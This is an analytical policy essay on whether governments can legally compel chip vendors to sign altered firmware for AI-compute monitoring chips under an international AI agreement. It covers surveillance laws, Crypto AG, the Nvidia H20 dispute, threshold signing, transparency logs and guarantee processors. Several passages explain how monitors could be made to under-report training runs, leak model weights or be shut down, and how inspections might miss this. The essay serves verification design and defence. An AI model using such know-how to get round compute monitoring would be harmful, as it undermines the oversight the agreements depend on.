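The argument for distrusting a rival's hardware has four premises:

1. The vendor's home state can order the vendor to sign altered firmware.
2. The order can stay secret.
3. The vendor cannot effectively refuse.
4. The state that relies on the chips cannot tell altered chips from honest ones.

If all four are true, a state that has found no tampering has learned almost nothing, because it would have found none either way.

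The argument can be persuasive even if none of its premises is certain. Suppose an official thinks the first premise has a 70% chance of being true, and that each of the others has a 70% chance if those before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If better inspections cut the chance of the fourth premise to 10%, the total drops to about 3% without any change in the law. These percentages are invented, and they cover only whether the rival could subvert the chips, which it might decide not to do if it values the agreement.

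### Testing the premises

| Route | Who orders | What the vendor must do | Court review | Secrecy | Reach abroad | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act (US) | Federal judge | Help carry out a warrant, perhaps by writing and signing code | Yes | Only if the judge seals the case | Weak, because warrants seldom cover property abroad | Order to Apple in 2016, later cancelled |
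| National security letter (US) | FBI | Hand over customer records | Only if someone goes to court | Usual | Does not cover devices | 8,865 letters in 2025, for records only |
| Section 702 directive (US) | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Help collect foreign intelligence | Court approves the programme but not each target | Yes | Strong, because targets must be abroad | Possibly Yahoo's email scanner |
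| Capability notice (Britain) | Home Secretary | Keep a capability ready for warrants | A Judicial Commissioner must approve | Yes | Covers foreign firms, but courts cannot enforce interference notices against them | Notice to Apple in 2025 |
| Capability notice (Australia) | Attorney-General | Build a new capability | None beforehand | Yes | Covers foreign suppliers to Australian users | No public example |
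| National Intelligence Law (China) | Intelligence agencies | "Support, assist, and cooperate" | No dependable route | Yes | Agencies may work abroad | No public example |
| Vulnerability rules (China) | Standing duty to the industry ministry | Report flaws within two days | None beforehand | Limits on telling people abroad | Unclear for foreign vendors | Alibaba Cloud suspended from a partnership in 2021 |

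China's general duty to cooperate most supports the premise that a state can order a signature. In the United States, whether the state can do so depends on the order's purpose. Section 702 is a plausible basis for an order meant to steal secrets from a foreign data centre, but no American statute clearly covers one meant to send false reports to a foreign inspector. National security letters and China's vulnerability rules do not compel signatures, although the state may learn through China's rules of a flaw that makes a signature unnecessary.

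Secrecy is easier to establish. Every route that could plausibly compel a targeted update has a secrecy rule except the All Writs Act, and a judge can seal cases brought under that Act. The orders sometimes leak. Journalists reported the British notice to Apple within weeks, and Yahoo's scanner about a year and a half after the demand. But a state that wants to hide a training run needs secrecy only until the run ends, and a run may take a few months.

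A vendor's ability to refuse an order varies more between countries. Apple resisted for six weeks in 2016, until the government dropped the case. Yahoo fought its directives and lost, and Lavabit gave up its keys and closed. An American vendor can therefore delay an order and may defeat it, especially if the government has read a statute too broadly, while a Chinese vendor has no dependable way to do either.

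The fourth premise depends more on engineering and access than on law. Scher and Thiergart warn that current AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, but they also argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Negotiators can therefore do more about this premise than about the others. Neither government is likely to repeal its intelligence laws for an AI agreement, but both might let in more inspectors.

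### When the chip hides a violation

Suppose the 10,000 monitoring chips come from an American vendor and sit in American data centres, and China relies on their reports. Suppose also that the US government wants some of the chips to under-report how much computing takes place. Neither a search warrant nor a surveillance order would authorise this.

The president could instead approve a covert action, a secret operation to influence events abroad. The statute on covert action does not let the president authorise a breach of any other federal statute or make private companies take part, so an American vendor that objected would have a good case. But China could not rely on the vendor to object, because a company that depends on export licences and government contracts has reasons to cooperate. China would also have no way of knowing that the government had asked.

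Now suppose the vendor is Chinese, the chips are in Chinese data centres, and the United States relies on them. The Chinese government could cite the duty under the Cybersecurity Law to provide technical support for national security, and the vendor would have little chance of refusing. The United States should assume that the first three premises are true and concentrate on detecting altered chips.

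The chance that a random inspection finds an altered monitor depends heavily on how many AI chips each monitor watches. Suppose China wants to hide a training run on 4,000 AI chips. If each monitor watches 1,000 chips, China needs to alter only four monitors, and inspectors who check 100 of the 10,000 monitors at random have about a 4% chance of finding one. If each monitor watches only eight chips, China must alter 500 monitors, and the same check has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that inspectors can recognise altered firmware and that nobody restores the normal firmware before they arrive. An inspecting state should still prefer to have more monitors, each watching fewer chips.

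### When the chip spies or shuts down

If the vendor answers to the inspecting state, the inspected state is the one at risk. For example, the United States might rely on reports from an American vendor's chips in Chinese data centres. American intelligence agencies would also like a copy of a Chinese AI model, and would probably use section 702 to get one, provided they can still serve a first directive now that section 702 has lapsed.

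Random inspections help China less here, because one altered chip in the right place may be enough. A better protection is to limit how much data a monitor can send out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a monitor limited to one kilobyte an hour would need more than 100,000 years to leak it. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single report, and would expose the whole model if the agencies already had an encrypted copy.

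The United States might also want to turn the chips off. Disabling five out of 10,000 would achieve little, since a data centre can replace them. To do serious damage, the vendor would have to disable most of them, and China would notice at once. The vendor could quietly prepare for the shutdown by sending every chip a firmware image with a hidden trigger.

If the chips stop working without a new update every three months, as in the design by Petrie and colleagues, the government can disable them without compelling a signature, by forbidding the vendor to send updates. If renewal dates were spread evenly over 90 days, about 111 of every 10,000 chips would stop each day, and none would be running after three months.

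The US export restrictions on Huawei are a partial precedent. After the Commerce Department imposed them in May 2019, Google could no longer freely supply the company with its Android software, though a temporary licence allowed updates to existing phones until August 2020. Those phones kept working without updates, but monitoring chips with an expiry date would stop working. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

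A Chinese vendor's chips in American data centres would pose the same dangers to the United States, and these would be greater because the vendor must report flaws to its government. China could also use its own export controls to stop updates.

American law is thus better suited to spying through the chips than to making them report false information, while Chinese law can plausibly support both. China takes a greater legal risk by letting American chips into its own data centres than by relying on American chips in American ones.

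### What American safeguards offer a foreign government

Most US legal safeguards are designed to protect people in the United States and companies that receive orders, not rival governments. For example, FISA requires the target to be a foreign power or its agent, which protects an American suspect but not a foreign government, because a foreign government is a foreign power by definition.

Constitutional limits are also weak abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents. President Biden gave foreigners some protection in 2022 through Executive Order 14086, which requires surveillance to be proportionate and created a body to hear complaints. Only people from countries approved by the Attorney General, mainly European ones, can complain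 to it, and the order lists learning about a foreign government's capabilities and intentions as a legitimate purpose of surveillance. A later president could revoke the order.

A foreign government would struggle to begin a lawsuit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the US government was likely to intercept their messages. A foreign government with five altered chips in its data centre would have the same problem until it found them.

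A treaty partner's best hope is that the vendor will challenge the order in court to protect its own business. Apple and Yahoo both spent heavily on fighting orders, and a chip company with large foreign sales would have a strong motive to do the same. But the treaty partner could not instruct the vendor or attend the proceedings, and it might not learn of a defeat until years later.

The agreement itself could help protect a state that relies on a rival's hardware. Each state could promise not to order updates that interfere with the monitors, and Congress could turn that promise into a statute giving vendors a right to refuse such orders. American courts have tried since an 1804 case to read statutes consistently with the country's international obligations. But a clear later statute overrides a treaty in American courts, so Congress could withdraw the protection.

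Congress has put national security ahead of verification before. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The other side would at least know about a refused inspection, but not about a secret exception for firmware.

### Crypto AG

One objection to this argument is that a state doesn't need a legal order, because it can buy the vendor, pay it or recruit someone inside it.

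The best evidence for the objection is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, based on an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. Its founder had already cooperated with American intelligence for years. American codebreakers helped design weaknesses into the machines, and the two agencies read the messages of many governments that used them. The German service left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

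No law forced Crypto AG to do any of this. Its location in a neutral country helped attract customers but did not protect them. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company.

Some customers were suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he did not know the secret. The operation continued for another quarter of a century, which strongly supports the premise that customers can fail to see the difference.

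A legal order lets a state use a vendor that is too large to buy secretly or whose managers don't want to help. As this case shows, a spy agency could buy a small private company in Switzerland, but it could hardly buy one of the world's most valuable chip companies without anyone noticing.

An order can also keep honest employees quiet. Crypto AG's engineers sometimes found the weaknesses in its machines, and most could not be told why they were there. American codebreakers suddenly lost the ability to read Syria's messages, apparently because an engineer had repaired the machines there, and the chief executive dismissed him in 1977. By contrast, a company under a secret order can tell the engineers it needs about the order, and they may go to prison if they talk. In the United States, immunity from lawsuits also removes one of the company's reasons for refusing.

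Compulsion also has drawbacks for the state that uses it, because a written order involves lawyers, officials and perhaps a judge, any of whom may object. An agency that has recruited one person with access to the signing system avoids all of them. Repealing every law that could compel a signature would therefore slow subversion and limit it to vendors that a state could buy, persuade or penetrate, but it would not make a rival's chips trustworthy.

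### China's complaint about the H20

China publicly raised the fear of spying and remote shutdown in 2025. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed to comply with American export limits. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain backdoors that let their makers control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Ten days later China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and hand over supporting documents.

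China's cyberspace regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia over the H20 chip. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The state news agency Xinhua described the purpose of the summons as protecting Chinese users' data (*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Neither the regulator nor Xinhua described a backdoor found in an H20.

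Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, saying its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued against US proposals to require such features. It compared them to the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but left the American government a way to read them. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip.

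The denial is plausible, since a backdoor could have ruined Nvidia's sales. But it describes the chips as they were in 2025, and a chip sold without a backdoor can still accept an altered update later if its maker signs one. Nvidia also wrote that established law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. That overstates how settled the law is, because no higher court has ruled out another order like the one Apple received in 2016.

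A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely fine for the company at no more than 500,000 yuan. The greater risk was a formal security review. Micron, an American memory chip maker, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and operators of critical Chinese infrastructure had to stop buying its products.

Without waiting for a review, Chinese officials had by 12 August sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The emphasis on government work fits a real security fear, but the notices would also have helped Chinese chipmakers win customers, and the summons came during trade talks. The episode is therefore better evidence that the argument for distrust is politically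 useful than that Chinese experts had found a problem.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), the American proposal that worried China, was still not law in early December 2026. Senators introduced it on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to countries such as China. A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

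Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law. But both chambers still have to vote, and the White House can press for changes.

The committee's version of the bill requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, quotes a definition that covers mechanisms enabled by software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones such as periodic audits of the data centre. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also mentions audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities.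 The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so the bill does not necessarily require any change to firmware.

The department would have up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the basic requirement. It could add stronger mechanisms later, perhaps as late as four years after enactment. Vendors and others would have to report signs that someone had tampered with a mechanism or that a chip was unaccounted for.

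None of this would compel vendors to sign a targeted update, because if the department chose a firmware mechanism, they would sign the same publicly known feature for every exported chip. China's fear still has some basis, because location reports could reveal which chips are in which data centre, and anyone planning to alter five particular chips would need that information. Rehman wants the department to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty, but the register would also help an intelligence agency choose its targets.

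On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Eastland adds that the software can track chips' locations for US government audits, and that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

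Customers install the program themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported earlier that November that the program estimates a chip's location from the chip's own data and from network delays, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. The software is therefore not a hidden backdoor, and it does not contradict the company's 2025 denial. But Nvidia was under heavy political pressure over smuggling, and without any public order it changed what its foreign customers had to run, which a foreign government that studied only American statutes would have missed.

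### Excluding Huawei

Other governments have treated a vendor's legal position as a reason to ban it without evidence of sabotage. Australia did so most plainly in August 2018, when it told telephone companies that they could not adequately protect 5G mobile networks if they used vendors likely to receive foreign government directions that conflicted with Australian law. It did not name Huawei, but Huawei said the ban applied to it. Less than four months later, Australia passed the assistance law, which lets its own government direct vendors too.

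Britain first had a centre in Banbury inspect Huawei's code. In January 2020 it allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the outer parts of 5G networks. Six months later it banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government said it acted because American sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips, which British experts could not confidently assess. In 2024 German operators agreed with their government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

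These bans show that governments find the argument for distrust convincing enough to spend large sums acting on it. They are weaker evidence that the argument is right, because they also protected domestic or allied suppliers and pleased the United States, which had lobbied for them.

A telephone company that distrusts a supplier can buy from another, but switching suppliers cannot solve the problem for monitoring chips, because two rival governments have to accept the same device. Replacing Huawei with Nvidia, or the reverse, only changes which government distrusts it. The inspecting state fears false reports if the inspected state supplies the device, and the inspected state fears espionage if the inspecting state does.

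### Vendors in third countries

The two states might choose a vendor from a country that neither controls. This removes the simplest route, since neither could give the vendor an order as its home government. But the third state may have powers like those in Britain or Australia, and its intelligence service might help one of the rivals in return for a favour. Crypto AG's customers wrongly trusted the company because it was Swiss.

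The United States can also pressure foreign companies that depend on American technology. The Match Act, which lawmakers attached to the same defence bill, would restrict the chipmaking equipment that firms such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. Under a softened provision, the companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

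The bill suggests that an American government might try to stop a third-country vendor from maintaining its products, though it would not let the United States order a Dutch company to sign anything. Stopping maintenance could be enough to shut down monitors that need regular updates. China could use its market in a similar way, since ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from there.

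Many chips do not have a single home anyway. Suppose a company designs the monitoring chip in California, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and the company's staff in Ireland sign its firmware. Three governments then have some way in:

- **The United States** could order the parent company to prepare an altered image, and the parent could instruct its Irish staff to sign it. Donald Clarke made the same point about Huawei's subsidiaries.
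- **Ireland** could try to use its own laws on the signing staff, or seize the device that holds the key.
- **Taiwan** could order the factory to change the read-only code or the fused digest of the vendor's public keys, so that some chips would accept a second signing key. The factory would have to do this before the chips left, and might not know which ones would end up in the data centre that mattered.

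Irish law might forbid the staff to obey the American order, but this would not necessarily protect them. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American courts from demanding it. The parent company would have to choose which country's law to break, and would probably be more afraid of the country where it has more staff and sales. It could also replace Irish employees who refused, or move the signing system to California.

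The location of the signing staff protects a treaty partner only if the parent company cannot overrule them. Opening more signing offices would increase the risk if each could sign alone, because every host government would gain a way to obtain a valid signature.

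## Whether shared signing, public logs and fixed firmware can withstand a legal order

A vendor can make compelled signing harder by having offices in several countries sign updates and building chips that accept an update only after more than one office has signed. A state would then need help from people it cannot order. Public logs leave the vendor's key in use but make it hard to use secretly, while fixed firmware cannot be changed at all. Each design blocks some orders but not others, and most make security flaws harder to fix.

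### Three signatures out of five

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering companion to the guarantee-processor proposal, give sample code for shared signing. The chip goes through these steps:

1. It computes the digest of the new firmware.
2. It reads the attached signatures one by one, and skips any from a signer who is not on its list or whose signature it has already counted.
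3. It checks each remaining signature with that signer's public key.
4. It accepts the firmware once it has valid signatures from k of the n holders on the list.

Suppose the 10,000 monitoring chips accept firmware only if three of five key holders have signed it. The key holders are the vendor in California, a testing laboratory in Maryland, a cloud company in Seattle, a laboratory in Beijing and a foundation in Geneva. If American law allows it, the US government can order the three American holders to sign an altered image for five of the chips and keep the order secret. Those chips will accept the image, and the holders in Beijing and Geneva will never see it.

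If the cloud company's key went to a second Chinese laboratory instead, the United States and China could each order two holders to sign, and neither could complete an update alone. The vendor might still sign under an American order, but the chips would reject the image until a holder in Beijing or Geneva also signed.

The Geneva foundation is now the weak point, because either rival needs only the foundation's signature. Being based in Switzerland did not protect Crypto AG's customers, and a spy agency could bribe or hack the foundation. The two states should also count key holders by who can force them to sign, rather than by where they are registered. If the foundation kept its key on an American company's servers, the United States might control three keys after all.

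Requiring more signatures would protect against this, but it would also make updates easier to block:

| Signatures required | Holders a state needs to force an update | Holders it needs to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to n + 1, which is six here. Any rule that makes it harder to force an update therefore makes it equally easier to block one. (Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the volume on treaties, give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too low. Under a three-of-five rule, two refusals still leave three willing signers.)

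### A blocked security fix

With two holders each and a three-of-five rule, China and the Geneva foundation could approve an update that the United States opposed. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, but a state can also veto a security fix.

Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that would let Chinese officials forge the monitors' reports. If four of five signers must approve a patch, the two Chinese laboratories can keep the flaw open for as long as they say the patch needs more testing. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because careful engineers also ask for more tests.

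A refusal to sign does more damage if the chips need a new update every three months to keep working. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could bypass the controls on its own chips, then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign updates. They propose requiring every approving state to sign a change of rules, but letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware. The chips would keep running, but any existing flaws would remain.

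States could also abuse extensions. After all of them have agreed on stricter firmware, a few might secretly extend the old version for chips in a hidden data centre. If approving the new firmware and extending the old one each require three signatures out of five, at least one key holder would have to sign both. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and rejects conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

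Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the list of signers. A state that briefly controlled three of the five holders could replace the other two and keep control permanently. As a safeguard, David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who developed the original concept, called for "a quorum to change the quorum" in *flexHEG*, a talk about the design. He also called for updates that can permanently limit what later updates may do. For example, the chip could require all five signatures for any change to the list.

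A key holder who signs without inspecting the firmware adds little protection. A vendor under orders could present the altered image as a routine fix, so each holder needs the source code, the tools to rebuild the firmware and engineers who can read it. Those engineers will learn of every flaw an update fixes before the chips receive it. The Beijing laboratories could report these flaws to China's industry ministry, as Chinese rules encourage, and the American holders could tell the National Security Agency. Shared signing makes a targeted update harder to force but gives both governments earlier knowledge of flaws they could exploit.

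### Two processors in place of one

Two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification instead of sharing firmware. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes everything through both processors and locks if their outputs differ. An order to one vendor would corrupt only one processor, and the mismatch would reveal the change. Aarne and Petrie guess that the duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the system's cost.

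This would work well against false reports but less well against a shutdown, because either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a different output. Both blocs would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

### Retiring the vendor's key

Baker and colleagues consider a case where the inspecting state does not trust the chip's designer, which is harder than the case most hardware security research assumes, where the factory is untrusted. They say secure key revocation "appears needed" to keep the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates. They add that cryptographic systems already commonly support revocation.

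Burning a fuse on a chip can revoke a public key, so that the chip rejects anything signed with the matching private key. If inspectors from both states watched technicians burn that fuse in all 10,000 monitors, a later order forcing the vendor to sign an update or hand over the private key would have no effect on those monitors.

Revoking a signing key is much less useful after an order has arrived. A vendor under a non-disclosure order cannot warn anyone that its key is unsafe, and if only the vendor can revoke the key, the state can forbid it to do so. The revocation message must also reach the chips, and an inspected state that wanted false reports from five monitors could withhold the message from those five.

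The chip might also accept a second key that its designer never disclosed. Inspectors could look for one by taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and scanning them, which Baker and colleagues consider feasible but expensive. If neither side trusts the vendor's list of correct firmware digests, they propose that the two states jointly start a model of the chip with approved firmware and record the digests it produces.

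Compelled signing is hard to detect. One proposed safeguard is a hardware counter that increases with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware, so that inspectors can tell whether someone swapped the firmware between visits. The counter would not increase if the vendor had signed the new firmware under a government order, because that firmware would be properly signed.

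Once the only key is retired, nobody can repair the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips would cost $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each. Separate monitoring devices should be much cheaper to replace, which is a good reason to keep them apart from the AI chips. The two states could also retire the vendor's key and transfer its authority to the five shared signers, but they would face the same arguments over security fixes.

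### A public record of every image

With a transparency log, the vendor keeps its signing key, but the chip refuses any firmware image missing from the public log. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) recommended this approach to software developers in 2018, calling it binary transparency. The ACLU's *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone* compares it to the public logs of website certificates that browsers already use, but warns that the tools for software were new and not widely tested.

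Companies have since used such logs in real products. Apple built one into Private Cloud Compute, the AI service it announced in 2024. An iPhone sends requests only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in Apple's public log.

A monitoring chip could check that an image is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator combines the digests of all the images in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest remains, and signs that top digest. To prove that an image is in the log, the vendor supplies the few digests that connect it to the top, and the chip uses them to recompute the top digest. A log of n images requires about log₂ n digests per proof. For a million images, that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

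If chips reject any firmware image that isn't in the public log, a state that wants to alter five chips needs the vendor to log the altered image, and anyone watching the log can then see an extra release. Taking the signing key would not get around this, because the key does not let the state add an entry to the log.

A public log is useful only if the vendor issues one image for each chip model and publishes the code. If every chip had its own image, five odd entries would be invisible among 10,000. The code must be public because the vendor could pass off an extra image as a repair for one customer if outsiders saw only a digest.

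The chips might also install an image before anyone has studied it. The designers could require a delay of, say, 14 days between logging and installation, but this would also delay real security fixes. In the earlier example of a flaw that left chips exposed for 88 days, the delay could extend the exposure to 102 days, and attackers could study the published patch in the meantime.

### Gagged operators and split logs

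A gag order on the log's operator would not by itself hide the altered image, since the operator could stay silent while the entry remained public. The government might argue that publishing the entry reveals its secret order. The vendor could reply that it cannot both obey the order and keep it secret, because the chips will not run an unpublished image. A judge might then cancel the order or tell the log's operator to help.

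The operator could help by showing the five chips a version of the log that contains the altered image and showing everyone else a version without it. Each version would have a valid signature, and a chip that saw only one could not detect the split. The operator could never merge the two versions, because each top digest depends on everything beneath it. But altered firmware already running on the five chips might ignore later evidence of the split, unless a fixed part of the chip checked the log.

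Computer scientists have proposed independent witnesses as a defence. Each witness stores the last top digest it saw and signs a new one after checking that the log has changed only by adding entries. The chip requires signatures from several witnesses as well as the vendor.

Suppose there are nine witnesses and the chip requires signatures from six of them. Two conflicting logs would each need six signatures, so at least 6 + 6 − 9 = 3 witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. A state would therefore have to compel at least three witnesses to split the log, and it might then succeed if it also kept the others from comparing the logs they had signed.

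In 2016 Ewa Syta, Bryan Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CoSi, in which more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds. The combined signature comes with the update, so a chip can check it without an internet connection, which suits monitors whose owners keep them offline. A related system from 2017, Chainiac, added servers that rebuild the program from its source code and sign only if the result matches the vendor's file.

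A witness's signature means that an image is public, not that it is safe. Witnesses therefore have less reason than key holders to argue about a security fix, although four of the nine could still block a fix by refusing to sign. Running the witnesses would be fairly cheap. The difficulty is finding enough of them that neither state can order or persuade, and CoSi's speed doesn't make that easier.

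### A flaw in the release that everyone gets

A state could get around the log by ordering the vendor to hide a flaw in the ordinary release that activates on the five chips. Witnesses would sign that image like any other, because it would be in the log.

Publication gives outsiders a chance to find the flaw, but they may take a long time to find it. In 2024 an attacker put malicious code into two public releases of XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks after the first release because logins to his computer were taking half a second too long. Monitoring chips would have far fewer users who could notice a problem like this.

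Even public suspicion of a planted weakness may not lead to a quick response. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers in which the National Security Agency may have planted a weakness. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 how such a weakness could work, but the US standards agency did not tell people to stop using the method until 2013.

The ACLU also recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get a file identical to the vendor's. These would expose code added after the engineers finished writing the program, but not a subtle mistake in the source code itself. A vendor that keeps its code private can still have a second team repeat every build. A state then could not order the release team to alter the file without another part of the company finding out.

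### Hiding the target from the vendor

The vendor can single out five chips when it delivers an update only if it knows who is requesting it. The ACLU therefore advises developers to let anyone copy and redistribute their updates, and to let users download them anonymously. It objects to signatures for individual devices, such as those Apple uses, because they make it easier to target malware and let the company recognise each device.

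Suppose a vendor could not recognise its target and sent the altered image in reply to one request in 100, at random. A data centre that downloaded the firmware once would have a 1% chance of getting the altered image. A watchdog that made 100 anonymous requests would have a 63% chance of catching the vendor.

Downloading firmware anonymously would protect an inspected state from a vendor in the inspecting state. A Chinese data centre could fetch the firmware from a copy hosted in Brazil and distribute it internally, so an American vendor would not know which request came from China. The drawbacks are small, though the vendor would lose an easy way of knowing which customers still had old firmware.

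Anonymous delivery would barely help an inspecting state that fears false reports, because in that case the data centre's operator would be helping its own government and would willingly install the altered image. The inspecting state needs to know that all 10,000 chips run the same firmware, and it cannot learn this from anonymous delivery.

Anonymous delivery would not stop a hidden trigger either. Chip designers could hide each monitor's serial number from its updatable firmware and have fixed code add the number to the reports. A trigger could then no longer depend on specific serial numbers, but it could still respond to a date or a particular workload.

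### Open hardware and its update rules

Petrie and colleagues proposed guarantee processors, known as flexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), that would combine an open design with shared signing. An earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described firmware that several parties would jointly control and renew through regular broadcasts.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between chips that only report what they do and chips that enforce rules. If the chip only reports, the owner can choose whether and when to install updates, and the chip's reports identify the firmware version. This gives the owner time to study each update and prevents a vendor from disabling the chips by withholding updates.

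One proposal for chips that enforce rules is to use licences that expire. Each licence names the oldest firmware version it allows, and the chip stops if it has no current licence or its firmware is too old. The owner can load licences by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. But whoever controls the licences can force the owner to install new firmware.

Davidad's version would let authorities change the rules as often as every ten minutes to respond to emergencies, which allows almost 13,000 changes in 90 days. No human reviewer could study each change in ten minutes, so the review would have to be automatic, or the chip would have to limit what such a change could do. But Davidad also wants the hardware to protect the owner's secrets whatever firmware is installed later. If engineers could achieve that, an order to steal an AI model through an update would fail even if every signer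 obeyed it.

The designers could also include a basic version of the rules that nobody can revoke. If negotiations over the next update failed, this version might let the chip run slowly or only on small jobs, which would limit the harm from one signer's boycott. Petrie and Aarne warn, however, that nobody could patch a flaw in this fallback version without the users' cooperation.

Open designs are useful only if the manufactured chips match them. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000, which would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. The chance falls to about 0.5% if only five devices are altered. They also suggest sending devices to customers at random, so that a government that forced a factory to alter five chips could not choose which data centre received them.

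### The state of the hardware in 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027 and thought a major outside effort would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They estimated that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. They also mentioned a prototype that measures a chip's power use. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and another $2–10 million a funder announced in 2025 for a wider group of hardware projects. Together, these sums are near the bottom of the estimated range.

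*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms, still places flexHEG claims among those that need research and development. It finds that the mechanisms closest to use are mostly for monitoring and administration, while those most needed for treaties are not ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees. A government negotiating in 2026 could plan for flexHEGs, but they may not be ready when an agreement begins.

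Some researchers are instead trying to avoid any chip that both states must trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for all the data entering and leaving a data centre. It works roughly as follows:

1. The gateway rewrites parts of each data packet where someone might hide a message, and evens out the timing. It uses random numbers that the two states generate together, so neither can choose them.
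2. It computes a digest of the packet's contents and sends only the digest to the inspecting state.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the inspected state a copy of everything that leaves for the inspecting state. The inspected state can recompute the digests and confirm that nothing else went out.
4. The inspecting state later picks some digests at random. The inspected state must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

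If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but their paper presents only a design.

This approach could defeat an order to steal secrets through an update, because the inspected state would see any extra data on the fibre, no matter who signed the firmware. To guard against false reports, the inspecting state still has to trust the components it relies on, but it can get them from its own suppliers. The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving through the monitored cables, but it does not directly prevent the run itself. Because it covers only those cables, someone must guard the building against other cables, radios and memory sticks. The inspected state must also store all the recorded data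 for as long as the agreement lasts.

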